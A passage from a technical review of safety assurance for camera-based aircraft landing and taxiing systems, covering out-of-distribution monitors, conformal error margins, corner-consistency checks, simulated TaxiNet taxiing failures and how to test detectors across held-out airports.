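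All the unfamiliar examples were false detections from flights, image crops that the first network had wrongly marked as runways. Catching these is useful, as the example of the river with two bridges showed. But a crop without a runway is much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a real runway in haze or at a new kind of airport. Balduzzi and colleagues list approaches outside the permitted conditions and faulty images as further tests, but give no results for them. New runways are a particular worry because the network's uncertainty estimates for them were much too small in an earlier check. Estimates that are too small lower the score when it should be high, unless the four networks disagree enough to compensate.

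The genuine runways that the monitor rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see. Such images are difficult for any network, however many of them it was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed because methods based on uncertainty respond to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, and methods based on internal features respond to distance from the training data. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. Balduzzi and colleagues mention using only the disagreement between the networks, which should react less to images that are merely difficult, but according to Li and colleagues, better estimates of that kind of uncertainty don't solve the problem either.

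### Checking which features the network found

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try a more direct check in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a network to locate runway corners in LARD 2.0 images, and their monitor rejects a prediction unless the network has detected enough of the runway features it normally relies on. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. An algorithm then learned 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, and some combination of eight patterns closely reproduces the numbers for almost any patch.

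Some patterns occur about equally often in images from all four of the simulators and virtual globes used. Valentin and colleagues call these "contentful", because they presumably reflect the runway itself. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources are "stylistic" and presumably reflect textures or colours. About 82% of the network's reliance fell on contentful patterns. A second network, trained without a pretrained model, had nearly the same share (80%) but a larger median error (3.2 pixels instead of 1.9). The share is therefore a poor guide to which network is more accurate.

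The monitor is a simple formula that checks which patterns are present in an image. Each pattern can only raise the estimated probability that the network has what it needs. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning a random acceptable image scored higher than a random unacceptable one 96% of the time.

The unacceptable images were crops of the same scenes with all four runway corners out of view. This test has the same limit as Daedalean's, because it measures whether the monitor can detect a missing runway, not new weather. Valentin and colleagues also note that their sorting fails if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, because a pattern that responds to a clear sky would then count as contentful. The method improves on a bare score because an engineer can look at the missing patterns and see why the monitor rejected an image.

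### What a monitor cannot learn from familiar images

All these monitors learn only from familiar images but must recognise unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is possible in principle. If some images could belong to either group, no monitor can classify all of them correctly. They proved that learning can fail even when the two groups never overlap, and concluded that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

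Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Without further assumptions, a monitor may be unable to learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, however many familiar images it requests, because any finite set of training images is compatible with many boundaries. If the training images contain no approach with the runway lights on, such an image could be a normal approach that the engineers happened not to record, or one from conditions they meant to exclude. As with domain adaptation, the data are the same in both cases, so the monitor must be wrong in one of them.

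Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable. The simplest is that every unfamiliar image differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance. A monitor that accepts only images within that distance of a training image will never accept an unfamiliar one, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for cases without this gap, provided familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap and the probabilities of one kind vary smoothly from image to image.

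The gap assumption is plausible for a river that the detector mistook for a runway, but not for fading light, which passes through every level between noon and night. The number of training images needed is also a problem. Dividing each of the OOD monitor's four numbers into ten steps gives 10,000 combinations, which a large dataset could mostly cover. A colour crop of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, so ten steps for each would give 10^49,152 combinations. A monitor can avoid this by reducing an image to a few numbers, but it then misses shifts that leave those numbers unchanged, as with the frosted blur.

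Engineers can tune the threshold for flagging unfamiliar images on examples of the shifts they expect. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift may not suit another. They propose predicting the size of the network's error instead of sorting images into familiar and unfamiliar. In a test with a network that outlines bowel growths in medical images, their predictions of its IoU were off by 0.03 on average. They trained the predictor on artificially altered images and tested it on natural shifts, so the result is encouraging, but a runway in haze may not resemble any of the alterations used in training.

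Some shifts are also too slow to show up in a single image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over different time spans to catch both sudden failures, such as a light going out, and gradual changes in the surroundings. For a fixed debris camera, this could mean comparing this month's average image properties with last year's, because the average may drift as the runway ages even while each image stays within every limit.

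### Objects that leave no box

Missed objects are the most important errors in debris detection, and many monitors are poorly suited to catching them. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that work with laser scanners, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection. In that case, there is no low confidence score to warn of the error. A debris detector can therefore produce the same empty output for a clear runway as for one with a bolt it has missed.

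One solution is to examine the activations for the whole image instead of those behind each box. *TRIM* reviews several such monitors. For laser-scanner detectors, the early layers were more informative than the last ones because they preserve more spatial detail. If the same is true of cameras, the last-layer limits that Dario and colleagues used may be a poor choice for small objects such as distant runways and bolts, but their experiment did not compare layers.

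*TRIM* also objects to monitors that predict an overall score such as mAP for each image, because the system must eventually decide whether to raise an alert. This objection also partly applies to predicting the size of an error. A predicted IoU of 0.6 must still be compared with a threshold, although an engineer can at least base that threshold on the accuracy the landing requires.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) is about predicting missed safety-critical objects, while *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies statistical tests to the boxes a detector returns. A debris system would need the first more urgently. Like the detector, the failure predictor would need a very low false-alarm rate, because debris is so rare that false alarms would otherwise far outnumber missed objects.

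## Do stated error margins hold, and what happens to the aircraft when they do not?

A stated error margin holds for images like those engineers used to set it. On unfamiliar runways, Daedalean's network made larger errors, and they tended to be in the same direction. Errors in a consistent direction can pass through margins, consistency checks and filters and affect the aircraft's steering. In one set of simulated taxiing tests, an aircraft steering by camera met its requirement in only 55% of runs and left the runway in 9%.

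### A margin around the runway box

The second stage of a landing system works on a crop of the image, so the crop has to contain the whole runway. A detector's box often cuts off part of the runway. If each of the box's four sides is independently as likely to fall slightly inside the runway's edge as slightly outside it, only one box in 16 contains the whole runway, even if every box has a high IoU.

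Conformal prediction is a way to calculate how much to enlarge the box. It needs a finished detector and a set of labelled images, called calibration images, that played no part in training. For the left side of the box, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on n calibration images and record how many pixels the true left side lies outside the predicted one (a negative number if it lies inside).
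2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. To contain the true side at a rate of 1 − α, take the error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin.
4. In operation, move the left side of every predicted box outwards by this margin.

With 99 calibration images and a rate of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. A new image brings the number of errors to 100. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the margin covers it. This proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. Images that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable.

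The guarantee has to hold for all four sides of a box at once, so Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, divide the permitted failure rate α by four, again using the union bound. They trained two detectors on synthetic LARD images and asked for boxes that contain the whole runway 70% of the time. They tried a fixed margin in pixels and a margin proportional to the size of the box. In the last column, a box counts as correct only if it has a sufficient IoU and contains the entire runway.

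| Detector | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side (pixels) | mAP | mAP with containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | – | 0 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 77.1% | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional margin | 75.9% | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | – | 0 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 75.7% | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional margin | 73.9% | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

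In the first row, a good score hides a problem for the next stage. The scores of about 56 in the last column are consistent with the higher containment rate of about 75%. If three quarters of the boxes are correct at every level of confidence, precision is about 0.75 throughout and recall stops at about 0.75, which gives an AP of 0.56.

All four versions met their stated coverage, exceeding it by a few percentage points because the union bound is conservative. The boxes grew by only 11 to 16% in length and width on average. Daedalean's system instead enlarges every box threefold, which is simpler and safer, but the runway then spans only about 43 of the crop's 128 pixels.

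A rate of 70% is far too low for landing, and higher rates need more calibration images. The rank in step 3 cannot exceed n, so with four sides n must be at least 4/α − 1. That is 399 images for a 99% rate and about four million for a failure rate of one in a million. With fewer images, the method can only return an unlimited margin.

### When the promise lapses

The guarantee is an average over all images. If three quarters of the images show distant runways and the margin is wide enough on all of those, it can fail on 40% of the close ones and still achieve 90% overall. The guarantee also applies only to boxes that the detector drew, so it does not help with missed runways or debris. If the detector finds a six-pixel bolt, a margin of 7 pixels on each side makes the box 20 pixels wide, which is still precise enough to send someone to look.

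Under distribution shift, the new image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the rank argument fails. Suppose daytime errors follow a normal distribution, and engineers set a one-sided margin that covers 90% of them. If errors are twice as large at dusk, the same margin covers only 74%, and nothing in the output indicates the drop.

Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration images that match the test conditions. Their results cannot show how far the containment rate falls when the images don't match, because they report a single rate for synthetic and real images combined. About 4% of LARD's test images are real, so even if the margin had failed on all of them, the overall rate would have been only about 3 points lower.

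Weighted conformal prediction is meant to repair the argument by giving each calibration error the importance weight described earlier. In the example of 980 day images weighted 0.61 each and 20 night images weighted 20 each, the weights add up to about 1,000. A new night image adds its own weight of 20, and the method has to treat its unknown error as unlimited. That weight is 2% of the new total, so no finite margin can be guaranteed to contain even one side of the box in more than 98% of cases. With two night images among 100, the limit would be 83%. As with reweighting a test score, the method requires a pure covariate shift, accurate weights and images from every condition.

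Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about the images and adjust the margin during operation. For a target of 90%, a simple version widens the margin by 0.9 pixels after each miss and narrows it by 0.1 pixels after each success. Over T images, the margin therefore changes by the number of misses minus 0.1 × T. If it is 5 pixels wider after 1,000 images, there were exactly 105 misses, regardless of the weather. As long as the margin stays within fixed limits, the miss rate approaches 10% as T grows.

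This version needs the correct answer after every image. An aircraft could use satellite navigation to work out where the runway should appear, but then the margin would stop adapting when the satellite signal fails, which is when the camera matters most. The guarantee also applies only over the long run. If errors suddenly grow by 20 pixels, the margin is too small for about 23 frames in a row, or nearly four seconds at six frames per second.

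Zouzou and colleagues also mention robust variants, some of which use networks whose output can change only a limited amount when the input changes. These variants require a limit on the size of the input change, which is easier to justify for camera noise than for nightfall, which alters almost every pixel.

### Checking the corners against each other

A system can also check its measurements during the approach. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four runway corners and gives a standard deviation for each of their eight coordinates.

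For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the predicted corner is the weighted average of the grid positions. If two neighbouring cells share the weight equally, the predicted corner lies halfway between them, so the prediction can be finer than the grid. Training penalises both errors that are large relative to the stated standard deviation and large standard deviations themselves, so the penalty is lowest when the stated standard deviation matches the network's typical error.

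With three standard network designs, the average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same designs with a conventional final layer. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest raising them by about 20%. However, they split LARD's training images at random into training and validation sets. With about 450 images per runway, almost every validation image showed a runway that was also in the training set, so the results are for familiar, simulated runways.

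The consistency check comes from satellite navigation, where its name is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals fit a single position. Here, the four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's pose has six unknowns, which leaves two to spare. The check has four steps:

1. Find the pose that best fits all eight coordinates, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
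2. Calculate where the corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up. (The full calculation also corrects for how the pose responds to each coordinate.)
4. Reject the image if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If the errors are independent, normal and as large as stated, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It then exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of fault-free images. To test the check, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place. No pose fits such an outline, and the sums for these images were clearly separate from those for fault-free images. The test used only one artificial fault of one large size, so the smallest fault the check would catch remains unknown.

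The threshold also works as intended only if the stated uncertainties are accurate. If the true errors are 1.2 times as large as stated, the check rejects 4% of images instead of 1%. If they are three times as large, roughly the ratio estimated earlier for one of Daedalean's outputs on new runways, it rejects 60%, which would be safe but nearly useless.

### Errors that agree with each other

A more dangerous failure occurs when the errors in the corners are correlated. The eight corner coordinates can be wrong in eight independent ways, but six of these are indistinguishable from a change in pose, at least for small errors, so the check can detect only the other two. For example, a network trained almost entirely on 3-degree descents might place the corners of an unfamiliar runway partly where they would appear from the usual height. All four corners would then agree on a pose with the wrong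 height. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect the fault if all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated.

The database can cause the same problem. If it lists a runway as 5% shorter and 5% narrower than it is, every calculated distance is 5% too small, and the corners still fit perfectly.

The check is powerful in satellite navigation because the signals come from separate satellites, so a fault in one often leaves the others unaffected. Borrowing it is sensible, but that independence is much harder to justify for the four runway corners, which all come from one photograph, one network and one training set.

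Adding cameras helps only against errors that the cameras do not share. Paul and colleagues propose three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own network. This should protect against a dirty lens, but darkness affects all three cameras. In their tests, a network trained on afternoon images had a mean squared error of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, lower than the 21.6 of a network trained only on night images.

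### Unfamiliar runways cause bias as well as spread

Daedalean's results show that errors on unfamiliar runways tend to fall in the same direction. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors on training images were centred on zero, while errors on runways absent from training were more spread out and had medians away from zero. These runways caused most of the bias in the validation results. The errors were also higher for the angle between the runway's left and right sides, to which the calculated pose is fairly sensitive.

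The system's ensemble of four networks cannot reliably reveal such a bias, because all four learned from the same runways and may well make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the networks placed the runway's near end at 9, 10, 10 and 11 pixels. If they instead placed it at 26, 27, 27 and 28 when the true position was 10, the spread of their estimates would be just as small, but the average would be wrong by 17 pixels.

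Across the validation images as a whole, the ensemble's stated uncertainties were larger than its errors justified. Balduzzi and colleagues had expected them to be too small because the four networks were so similar, and they suspect some instability in training. Scaling all the uncertainties by one factor could correct the overall mismatch, but it would not remove a bias on a particular runway.

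Averaging over frames does not remove it either. Let each error consist of a constant bias b and a random part with standard deviation s. The average of k independent frames has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/k.

Using more frames reduces only the random part of the error. With a bias of 2 pixels and a random part of 6 pixels, 36 independent frames reduce the random part to 1 pixel and leave the bias at 2. If the frames are consecutive, Daedalean's correlation time of about 18 frames makes 36 frames equivalent to only two independent ones, so the random part is still 4.2 pixels. A filter that assumes independence would calculate an uncertainty of 1 pixel.

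Daedalean's pose filter assumes that errors are independent and average zero. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated a straight approach and a curved one 20 times each, and the filter removed most of the noise. However, they drew a new random error for each frame, from a distribution that excluded the runway with the clearest bias. The simulation therefore shows only that the filter works when its assumptions hold.

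### From a wrong estimate to a wrong turn

The best public evidence of how such errors affect an aircraft comes from simulated taxiing. Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A controller steers using these estimates, and the camera takes the next image from the aircraft's new position, forming a closed loop.

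In the version used in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), the turning command is tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ), where p is the estimated distance in metres and θ the estimated angle in degrees. The aircraft goes straight when the sum in brackets is zero. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the line. A constant 1-degree error in the angle moves it about 0.6 metres to one side.

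Random errors do much less harm than a constant error of the same size, because the aircraft turns too slowly to follow each one and they largely cancel out. A per-image score can be the same in both cases. The afternoon network's mean squared error of 3.3, for example, could come from a constant error of 1.8 metres or from random errors around zero. Boeing requires TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so a network with the constant error would fail, while one with random errors might pass.

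The feedback loop between perception and steering can also cause distribution shift. When an error pushes the aircraft towards the runway's edge, the camera takes pictures from positions that a well-steered aircraft seldom reaches.

### What drove the aircraft off the line

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they had to find the weak points themselves. They chose the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position at random, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

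In about 4,000 runs, the aircraft did this 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition and found several causes. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also did badly at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. They noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at that time. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that the shadow was the cause, because nothing else in the scene had changed.

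The third problem occurred between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the painted lines. The aircraft veered off completely there. Those 150 metres are 7.5% of the stretch that the tests covered, so they would have little effect on the average in a per-image test spread evenly over the stretch. But an aircraft rolling down the whole runway has to cross them.

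To find out which component caused the failures, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed all of them, so the controller had not caused the failures.

They then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
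| Retrained, conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |

The two retrained networks met the requirement about equally often, but the aircraft left the runway six times as often with one as with the other. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the intersection still caused failures.

Random runs find common failures quickly but are a poor way to find rare ones, since even 4,000 runs without a failure would allow a failure rate of 0.075%. NASA's SYSAI tool uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next simulation, favouring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues applied SYSAI to a similar centreline tracker trained on images from 9 a.m. The tracker usually succeeded until 1 p.m., when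 the wing's shadow reached the runway and the success rate dropped sharply.

They also varied the camera's brightness and contrast. In most failed runs the aircraft veered left onto the grass, which suggests a constant error more than a random one. In another experiment, they covered a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The patch had little effect in most positions, but it greatly reduced performance near the horizon or the front wheel.

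Chakraborty and Bansal divided position and heading into a grid of about a million states, used X-Plane images to find the steering command at each, and worked backwards from failure to find the states from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. Some starting states lead to failure even with perfect vision, such as one at the edge with the nose pointing outwards. Relying on the camera added further failures, mostly near the edges, where the camera captures only a small part of the runway if the aircraft faces away from the centreline. Errors were largest there, and the aircraft had the least room to correct them. The calculation finds failures that random runs might miss, but it covers one runway in one simulator, and a new time of day requires new images.

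### Newer closed-loop studies

Later studies replace the images with a simpler description of the network's errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts positions and headings into a limited number of states and models taxiing as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. This makes calculation easier, but a plain chain of this kind does not record whether a shadow is present, so it treats the errors a shadow causes in successive images as independent. If the network misjudges the aircraft's position in 10% of images, the probability of ten errors in a row is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but may be close to 10% if a shadow causes them.

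*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids that assumption. It checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway under every sequence of errors within the range found on simulated test images. It also compares controllers. A controller that reacts strongly to the estimated distance overcorrects and leaves the runway when that estimate is wrong, while one that relies heavily on the estimated angle can drift off course while steering as if it were aligned. A less sensitive controller can therefore make up for some of the network's errors. But because the error range comes from simulated images, the guarantee no longer holds under shift, for the same reason that a conformal margin doesn't.

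*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) considers a small version of TaxiNet in which the aircraft starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline and must stay on the runway for 16 seconds. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes autonomous taxiing as still unsolved. TaxiNet's two numbers locate the aircraft relative to the centreline but not on the airport, and according to the paper, no earlier camera-based taxiing system had given its position on the airport with a stated uncertainty.

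## How should a detector be tested under shift?

Engineers should test a detector on airports, seasons, cameras and kinds of debris that they kept out of training, and count the results by airport instead of by image. Most evidence looks limited when counted this way. A runway detector that works at all eight new airports where it is tested could still fail at up to 31% of all airports, at 95% confidence.

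### Turning the ODD into measurable conditions

The ODD determines which conditions a test has to include, but a phrase like "good visibility" is too vague to check an image against. The first step is therefore to express the ODD in quantities that software can calculate or a person can record. Balduzzi and colleagues did this for Daedalean's second network, which must work on images with a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5. They also listed conditions to record for each flight, including the sun's height and direction, the season, the clouds, the surrounding terrain and whether the runway lights are on.

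Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through the same step for the LARD dataset. They used the permitted ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, together with the camera's geometry, to work out where in the image a runway can appear and how large it can be. They also sorted the scene's contents by how much a person needs them to recognise a runway. The four-sided shape and the main markings are essential. Tyre marks and a control tower can help, but the detector should work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference, so a detector that fails when the grass turns brown has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature.

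From the ODD, Cappi and colleagues derived four requirements for the data and checked LARD against them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Check on LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Images resemble those from the real camera | left to future work |
| Completeness | Images cover all the conditions in the ODD | positions span the approach cone; airports are spread around the world |
| Representativeness | Each condition occurs as often as specified | training and test images have similar runway positions, shapes and sizes |
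| Accuracy | Labels are correct | software calculates the corners from the scene's geometry |

Cappi and colleagues checked representativeness by comparing the training set with the test set, which they assumed faithfully represents the ODD. This shows that the two sets resemble each other, but not that either resembles real operation. A set of images can also pass the completeness check by spanning the approach cone, even if some of the images lie outside it. Dario and colleagues later found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images they checked were inside the cone. If a test set has the same problem, its score mixes results from inside and outside the ODD.

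Sometimes the available data determine the ODD. Google Earth Studio could not show bad weather or realistic nights, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to clear daylight. They were honest about the restriction, and could lift it after adding a flight simulator. But an airline that reads only the test score may not notice that the limits came from the available software rather than the needs of its flights.

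Engineers also need to know how often each condition occurs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table that gives each parameter a range and a distribution and traces it to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. The paper applies the method to a collision-avoidance system that uses no camera. For runway images, Lindén and colleagues took positions from the signals broadcast by airliners approaching Lisbon. They compared fitting normal distributions to these positions with shifting each one by a small random amount. The shifted positions included some late turns towards the runway that the normal distributions missed. Recorded traffic therefore seems a better guide than an assumed distribution, although these records covered one airport and one type of aircraft.

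### What a coverage ratio misses

A coverage ratio is a simple way to check whether the data fill the ODD. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten equal intervals, which makes 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one image, so the ratio was 70%.

This ratio depends heavily on the size of the cells. With one interval per parameter, there is a single cell and the ratio is 100%. If each of the six parameters of the aircraft's pose were divided into ten intervals, there would be a million cells, and Daedalean's roughly 200,000 real images could fill at most about a fifth of them.

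Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the 300 empty cells correspond to dangerous flight situations, such as an approach that is both steep and far to one side, where data are hard to collect. Yet an aircraft that gets into such a position by mistake particularly needs correct guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest filling these gaps with altered or simulated images.

A filled cell is also weak evidence, because one image is enough to fill it and the ratio is based only on position. Approaches to a single runway on sunny afternoons could fill all 700 cells. The ratio also pools training and validation images, so it does not show what a separate test set would cover. A more informative measure would be the number of different airports in each cell of the test set, counted separately for night, rain and other conditions.

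Some gaps are harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues found some gaps in their data for a sun more than 70 degrees above the horizon, but they argue that the sun affects the camera in practically the same way at 90 degrees as at 70. They were more concerned about the shortage of bad weather. Deciding which gaps matter takes an expert. Galibert and colleagues tried a range of methods for assessing completeness and representativeness, and concluded that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis. They also recommend examining the trained network's errors, which can reveal gaps that the ODD's parameters do not describe.

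### Holding out whole groups

Before training begins, engineers should reserve whole airports, seasons, cameras and kinds of debris for the test. A random split would put near-copies of the training images in the test set. Some test images should be new in several ways at once, because an aircraft may reach an unfamiliar airport in its first winter with a replacement camera.

Debris in the test set should be separated from the training data at two levels, individual objects and whole categories. Testing on bolts that never appeared in training measures whether the detector has learned what a bolt looks like. Testing on categories that were entirely absent from training, such as every kind of plastic packaging, measures how it handles semantic shift. The two results should be reported separately, since a detector may do well on new bolts and still miss all the packaging.

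A test report should give the worst group's result alongside the average, and the large errors alongside the typical one. In Daedalean's validation, the median error for the runway's near end was 1.1 pixels on new approaches to Buochs and 1.6 pixels on random frames from the training flights. Buochs was the easier set by that measure. But the 95th percentile, which one error in 20 exceeds, was 31.9 pixels at Buochs and 18.3 on the random frames. On new runways it was 312.5 pixels.

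The worst group's result needs careful interpretation, because among many small groups one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of failing on each approach at each of ten airports, and engineers fly 20 approaches to each airport. The probability that at least one airport shows a failure rate of 20% or more is 76%, even though all ten are equally difficult. Engineers should therefore report the number of approaches in each group and collect new data from the worst one before concluding that it is harder than the others.

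### How many airports are enough?

Frames from one approach tend to fail together, and so do approaches to one runway if its surroundings or markings cause the error. The airport is therefore the safest unit to count. If the detector does not work acceptably at a share q of airports, and engineers pick n airports at random, the probability that it works acceptably at all n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that is compatible with such a result at 95% confidence.

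| Airports tested, none of them bad | Share of airports that could still be bad |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 130 | 2.3% |

Airbus' test on real approaches covered 10 airports, and Daedalean collected all its data at 14. LARD 2.0 has about 130 simulated airports in its test half, but even a perfect result on them would bound the share of bad airports only in the simulators. Engineers also have to fix the number of airports before testing. If they plan for 59 and find one bad airport, they cannot add a few more and keep the same 5% limit. A plan that tolerates one bad airport needs 93 to reach that limit.

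The calculation assumes that the test exposes every bad airport it includes. In practice, the few approaches tested at a bad airport may all succeed. If a bad airport is one where at least one approach in ten fails, ten independent approaches will reveal it only 65% of the time. The chance of drawing a bad airport and noticing it is then 0.65 × q, and it takes 91 airports to bring the limit on q down to 5%.

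The test airports must also be a random sample of those where the detector will be used. Companies usually test where they have partners, permission and good weather. Suppose 20% of an airline's destinations are in deserts or mountains that the test team never visits. A perfect result at 59 of the other destinations limits the share of bad airports in that 80% to 5%, but all the unvisited ones could be bad. The upper limit for the whole airline is then 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%. Choosing the test airports at random from the airline's full list of destinations avoids this problem.

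A short list of airports also makes testing easier, because each airport tested is a larger share of the list. If an airline has 100 destinations and tests at 45 of them, chosen at random, find no bad airport, it can conclude that fewer than five of the 100 are bad, provided the tests detect every bad airport in the sample.

### Combining different kinds of test

Real images from 59 or more airports will still contain few examples of thick fog or a cracked lens. Simulated conditions, artificial corruptions and a search for failures can fill some of these gaps, but each supports a different conclusion.

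| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out real images | errors with the real camera in real places | safety in conditions that nobody recorded |
| Simulated conditions | which single change causes a failure | the error rate with a real camera |
| Artificial corruptions | how strong a disturbance the detector withstands | performance in natural fog, rain or snow |
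| Targeted failure search | that a particular dangerous case exists | how often failures occur, or that none remain |

In a simulator, engineers can control each condition separately. Lindén and colleagues changed one condition at a time, measured the fall in AP, and found that the airport mattered most. Because they scored distant and close runways separately, they also found that clouds and time of day mattered more for distant runways, and the aircraft's orientation more for close ones. But changing one condition at a time cannot expose failures that occur only when two conditions combine, such as low sun on wet pavement, so engineers should then test combinations of the most harmful changes.

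Corrupting existing test images requires no new labels. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, made 50 altered versions of their test images, using ten corruptions at five strengths. The corruptions included noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and low contrast. They left out distortions that move objects within the image, because the labelled boxes would no longer fit. Testing all five strengths can show how strong a corruption must be before performance starts to collapse. The results may not carry over to real weather. A simple fog filter covers the whole image with haze, while real fog hides distant objects first. This difference matters for runways because the detector first needs to find the runway when it is farthest away.

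A failure search looks for the conditions that degrade performance most, as in the simulated taxiing studies. The cases it finds are not a random sample, so they should not be averaged with the other results. A search can also target shortcuts directly. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one small square of the image at a time and measured how far the calculated pose moved. The network depended mostly on the runway's corners and lines, as it should, but also on the horizon, which the researchers expected because the horizon contains useful information. The result still suggests testing on runways where hills or haze hide the horizon.

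If the detector steers the aircraft, the simulated tests should run in a closed loop, because scores on separate images can hide errors that build up.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

After deployment, images arrive faster than people can label them, so researchers have proposed several methods for estimating accuracy from the detector's outputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proposed one of the simplest in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of labelled images. Engineers find the confidence score that the detector exceeds on 90% of those images, for example 0.6. If its confidence exceeds 0.6 on only 75% of the images from a new airport, they estimate its accuracy there at 75%.

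Estimating a detector's accuracy from its confidence on unlabelled images works only if confidence falls along with accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that deep networks are often overconfident, and they correct the confidence separately for each class before making the estimate. No correction can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that identifying accuracy from unlabelled images is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor, so every such method relies on some assumption about the shift, even if its developers do not state it.

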